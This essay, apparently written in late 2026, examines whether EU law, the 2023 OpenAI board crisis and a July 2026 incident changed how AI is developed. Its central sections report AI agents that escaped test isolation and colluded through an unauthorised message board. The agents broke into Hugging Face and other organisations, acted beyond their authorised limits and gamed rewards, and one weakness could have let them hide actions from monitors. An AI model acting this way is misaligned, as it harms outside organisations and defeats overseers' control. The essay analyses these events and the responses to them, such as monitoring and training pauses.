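The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date by sixteen months, to December 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2028. A temporary delay like this can have a small permanent effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If, for illustration, 1,000 such systems enter the market each year and a tenth of them never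 change much, a sixteen-month delay leaves about 130 more systems permanently outside the rules.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the postponement left them in place. Developers must document their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce serious dangers. Training takes about six calculations per active weight per token, so V3, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about

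6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴,

a third of the threshold. A developer could use a similar design to avoid the stricter duties, but DeepSeek had the much more pressing reason that it was short of chips.

There is no good evidence yet that the EU AI Act has changed how anyone builds a model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and Meta refused. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published procedures in 2023, before the Act became law, for testing their models for dangerous capabilities, so their signatures don't show that the Act changed how they test. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers under the Act only since August 2026.

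European law has had a clearer effect on where companies offer their models. In 2024 Meta released a version of Llama that could process images, but withheld it from the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute with European regulators was over data protection.

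## Have scandals and accidents changed what developers build?

The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from first draft to law. A scandal or accident can make politicians act much faster, and developers may change their methods before any law requires it. AI companies had several such accidents in 2026. In the worst, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

### How a disaster becomes a law

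The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a new policy needs three things, which mostly develop separately. Officials have to recognise a problem, someone has to have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood has to favour action. When all three coincide, a "policy window" briefly opens. Kingdon thought officials often ignore a problem until a crisis, a disaster or a powerful symbol forces them to notice it. His window resembles Cournot's meeting of independent series of causes, since the timing of a disaster usually has nothing to do with the date of the next election.

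Thomas Birkland, who has studied such *focusing events* for decades, considers Kingdon's definition too broad. Birkland (2018) prefers to limit the term to sudden, unpredictable events. In his earlier work he also required the event to be rare, to cause harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, and to become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

Scandals and accidents attract attention more easily than they lead to new laws. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate. Interest groups then tried either to widen the issue or to contain it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) adds that such events work differently across fields and over time.

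A simple calculation shows why attention may not be enough. Suppose that the chance of lasting attention is 80 per cent, the chance of a workable proposal is 80 per cent, and the chance of enough political support is 10 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance of a law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4 per cent.

A disaster that makes attention certain raises the overall chance to only 8 per cent, while an election that raises the chance of political support to 50 per cent raises it to 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a bad enough disaster can also change the political mood.

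### Would governments heed a warning about AI?

People who worry about AI often hope for a *warning shot*, an accident that alarms everyone without ending in catastrophe. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought one would probably achieve little. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run.

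The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares thought the obvious response was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments pay for much of this research, few scientists do it, and hardly anyone profits from it, yet in his view campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasoned that if governments failed to act in the easier case, we should not expect them to act on AI.

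One test can shift our expectations only so far. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that governments are responsive or unresponsive to warnings. If responsive governments would have restricted the research with a probability of 60 per cent and unresponsive ones with a probability of 20 per cent, their failure to do so lowers the chance that they are responsive to

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

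There is still plenty of room for hope that governments will act on warnings. One commenter listed warnings they had acted on, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. The commenter suggested that governments respond better when the harm is sudden, when it could affect decision-makers personally, and when they already have options. Another commenter, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, found it easy to influence.

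Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so past successes with easier problems are little comfort. His reply depends on how hard the AI problem is, which was already the main disagreement. It also concerns only whether governments could solve the whole problem, and a warning shot could have an important effect without that, such as a law that delayed a dangerous system by two years.

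Soares also gave his verdict less than three years after the pandemic began, whereas a commenter with experience of political campaigns said that activists normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. This was some reform, though far less than the worldwide ban Soares had in mind.

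Perhaps the best reply at the time was that AI laboratories might react to a warning on their own, without a change in policy. Few people seem to have expected this. A prediction market mentioned in the same discussion gave a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028.

The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event persuades people only if they already know what it would mean. Its author was alarmed by ChatGPT, having already spent years thinking about what a talking computer would imply. Other possible warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what had happened. If so, preparation matters as much as the event, and the same accident could have had much less effect in 2022 than in 2026.

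### Five days at OpenAI

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 was a scandal about control of the company and involved no AI failure. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, so investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

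Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, and he rejoined it the following March. One of the three was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led a team with Jan Leike working on how to control AI more capable than people. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Sutskever founded a rival company, and Leike joined Anthropic. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, left that September and also founded a rival.

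The crisis is less clearly responsible for the later change in OpenAI's legal structure. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint directors. OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars, and investors had wanted a more ordinary company in return, so a similar change would probably have happened anyway. The crisis gave them another reason to insist by showing that a few directors could nearly destroy their investment over a weekend.

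OpenAI's research direction changed little after the November 2023 board crisis. Its next big advance was o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024. In May 2023, OpenAI had already published research on training models to solve mathematics problems step by step. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote that research, and both had left OpenAI by the time o1 came out.

If the board had won, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers. After some months of disruption, the same people would have built similar models for a different owner. That week was therefore a critical juncture for who controlled one of the leading laboratories, but probably not for what kind of AI its researchers built. The loss of the safety team could matter more in the long run, though we don't know what the team would have discovered or whether OpenAI would have used its findings.

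### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, able to run software and carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions and cooperated through an unauthorised message board. Looking for help with the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

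Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The damage was small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" and blamed it partly on cheating that training had accidentally rewarded. OpenAI had also run these internal tests without many of the safeguards it used for customers. When it later added the customer version's instructions and controls to similar tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

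Some breach like the one at Hugging Face was likely in 2026, because several companies were giving capable agents hard tests and weak supervision, though the choice of Hugging Face as the target was largely accidental. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. An OpenAI team had noticed some of these signs in late May. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April.

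Anthropic's incidents are less useful for judging whether the *response* would have come without OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for them or to make them public. Without the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed unknown for longer and caused less alarm.

The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* had proposed that an adequate warning would be an AI caught subverting security measures in a way that could only be explained by misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The breach came close to meeting this standard because the agents were clearly capable and clearly exceeded their task, but they were trying to pass a test, not to escape permanently.

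### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored each kind of work as it became safer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

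On 20 September another OpenAI research model got limited internet access, this time through a configuration error. The company paused training of its most capable models, along with testing and any other use of them that involved tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

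During that pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI still unveiled another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at nearly the same time.

Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties after its own incidents and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready.

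| Response | Time lost | Change that outlasted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement-learning pause | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest run on hold | Up to 28 August | More evidence of safe behaviour needed before a run |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | No live internet in frontier training |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | Several weeks | Review of training environments |
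| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Restricted computers for its most sensitive models |

OpenAI's two dated pauses total 25 days. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so 25 days of progress comes to about one point. The loss may have been smaller, since staff could prepare experiments during the pauses. It may also have been larger, since OpenAI's largest run began 39 days late if it would otherwise have started on 20 July.

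Even so, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. A pause at one company delays the best available model only if no competitor is about to release a better one. The breach probably delayed AI as a whole by a few weeks in 2026. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra could make that delay longer, but we can't say by how much until OpenAI or a competitor releases an equally capable model.

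Some of this time might have been lost even without the breach. OpenAI said it also slowed down because of early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. It based that judgement, made on 7 August, on Astra's abilities and not on events at Hugging Face. The rules would have required stronger safeguards in any case, but the breach made OpenAI apply them sooner and to more of its work.

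### What do developers do differently?

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. A model can now also earn credit for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely, and new exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them.

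The breach is the clearest case of an accident changing how developers make AI. It exposed specific habits that training had encouraged, and OpenAI is now training against them, though the models are still language models trained by reinforcement learning. If these habits had gone unnoticed for another year while the agents improved, companies might have sold those agents to millions of customers.

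OpenAI already monitored much of its training and its coding agents, but not the tests in which the breach happened. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools when a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

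Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A fixed budget then pays for 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, as much work. If computing grows fourfold a year, developers make up the difference in

log 1.2 / log 4 = 0.13 years,

or about seven weeks. The true figure is lower because not all computing needs monitoring. A constant cost of 20 per cent is also a single shift in date. It would slow AI year after year only if the share kept rising.

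OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their investigation was independent, but at OpenAI's request it covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In October METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

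Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's evaluators have started work. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Developers had withheld models before, usually because people might misuse them, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was concerned about the model's own behaviour. One decision does not establish a general practice, and OpenAI could release the model once its tests improve.

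Some of these changes are more likely to last than others. OpenAI's agents also broke into one of its own research systems, so the company has a selfish reason to keep them isolated and monitored. It has already built offline training environments and will lose little by continuing to use them. A company gives up secrets or sales when it embeds evaluators or withholds releases, and these measures mostly protect other people. If competition becomes fiercer or memories of July fade, I expect companies to drop these measures first.

 

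### Buying an extra year or two

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That forecast is his own judgement, and he acknowledged that the actual breach had done little economic damage.

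Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He thought researchers could now use an "extra year or two" to make AI safer before it reached critical levels of capability. Such a delay can change the outcome if it holds back capabilities more than safeguards. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included China. Altman agreed and promised to match the first step.

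Anthropic's own measures add much less than a year of delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing. About nine delays like Anthropic's six-week one would add up to a year. Amodei said that no security incident had caused this delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The breach may still have contributed indirectly, since it was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

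Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each record-breaking model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days. A wait of *w* days between generations allows at most 365/*w* generations a year, which is 26 for a 14-day wait but only four to six for the longer periods. The rule would hardly matter while a generation takes many months, but it would slow development a great deal if AI began to produce its own successors every few weeks.

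In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as under the proposed law, add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the law would therefore provide anything like the time Amodei said he wanted, and even that assumes researchers could not make progress with older models while they waited.

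Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of over a month. The post accepts that something in the schedule probably moved, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

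Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction of Amodei's essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that.

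### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. His argument has some force, because if the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind and China keeps its present pace, the United States would lose its lead by delaying for a year. Spreading the delay over several years would not help, because the lead shrinks by a month for every month of progress that American companies give up.

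Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well, through tighter chip controls and better protection against distillation. If American models came later, Chinese developers who learn from them would also have less to learn from. Beijing was hostile to his plan, and *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back and keep it out of international decisions about AI. However, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

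Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a common slowdown. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. A company that finds a fault can hold back a model without waiting for its competitors, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But it then bears the consequences of the delay alone, and may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

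Anthropic's policy has changed direction twice in a year, which is a reason to doubt that its present restraint will last. The company had promised not to develop more capable models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive was calling for everyone to slow down, and in November the company unilaterally delayed its next model.

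### From voluntary promises to law

Trump did accept some voluntary measures. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the accord, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

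Anthropic and OpenAI had already made stronger promises about evaluators, so the accord probably changed little for them. It could matter more for the other signatories, if they keep to it. The breach and the summer's other incidents probably sped up the agreement, since the president, who disliked regulation, had shown little interest in such an agreement before.

By early December 2026, five months after the breach, Congress had passed no law in response, so Soares's pessimism about governments has held up so far. His critics were right that laboratories might react anyway. The laboratories responded with better supervision and weeks of delay, though one critic had hoped for a couple of years.

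Political conditions may soon change, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters were unhappy about AI and that Democratic leaders want a bill. Among the existing proposals, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's would let regulators block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

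In Kingdon's terms, the problem is recognized, proposals exist, and the political mood has become somewhat more favorable. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds votes in both chambers to override him. If a law passes in 2027, the elections will be a large part of the reason, but the breach will also have given the law's supporters an example they did not have a year earlier.
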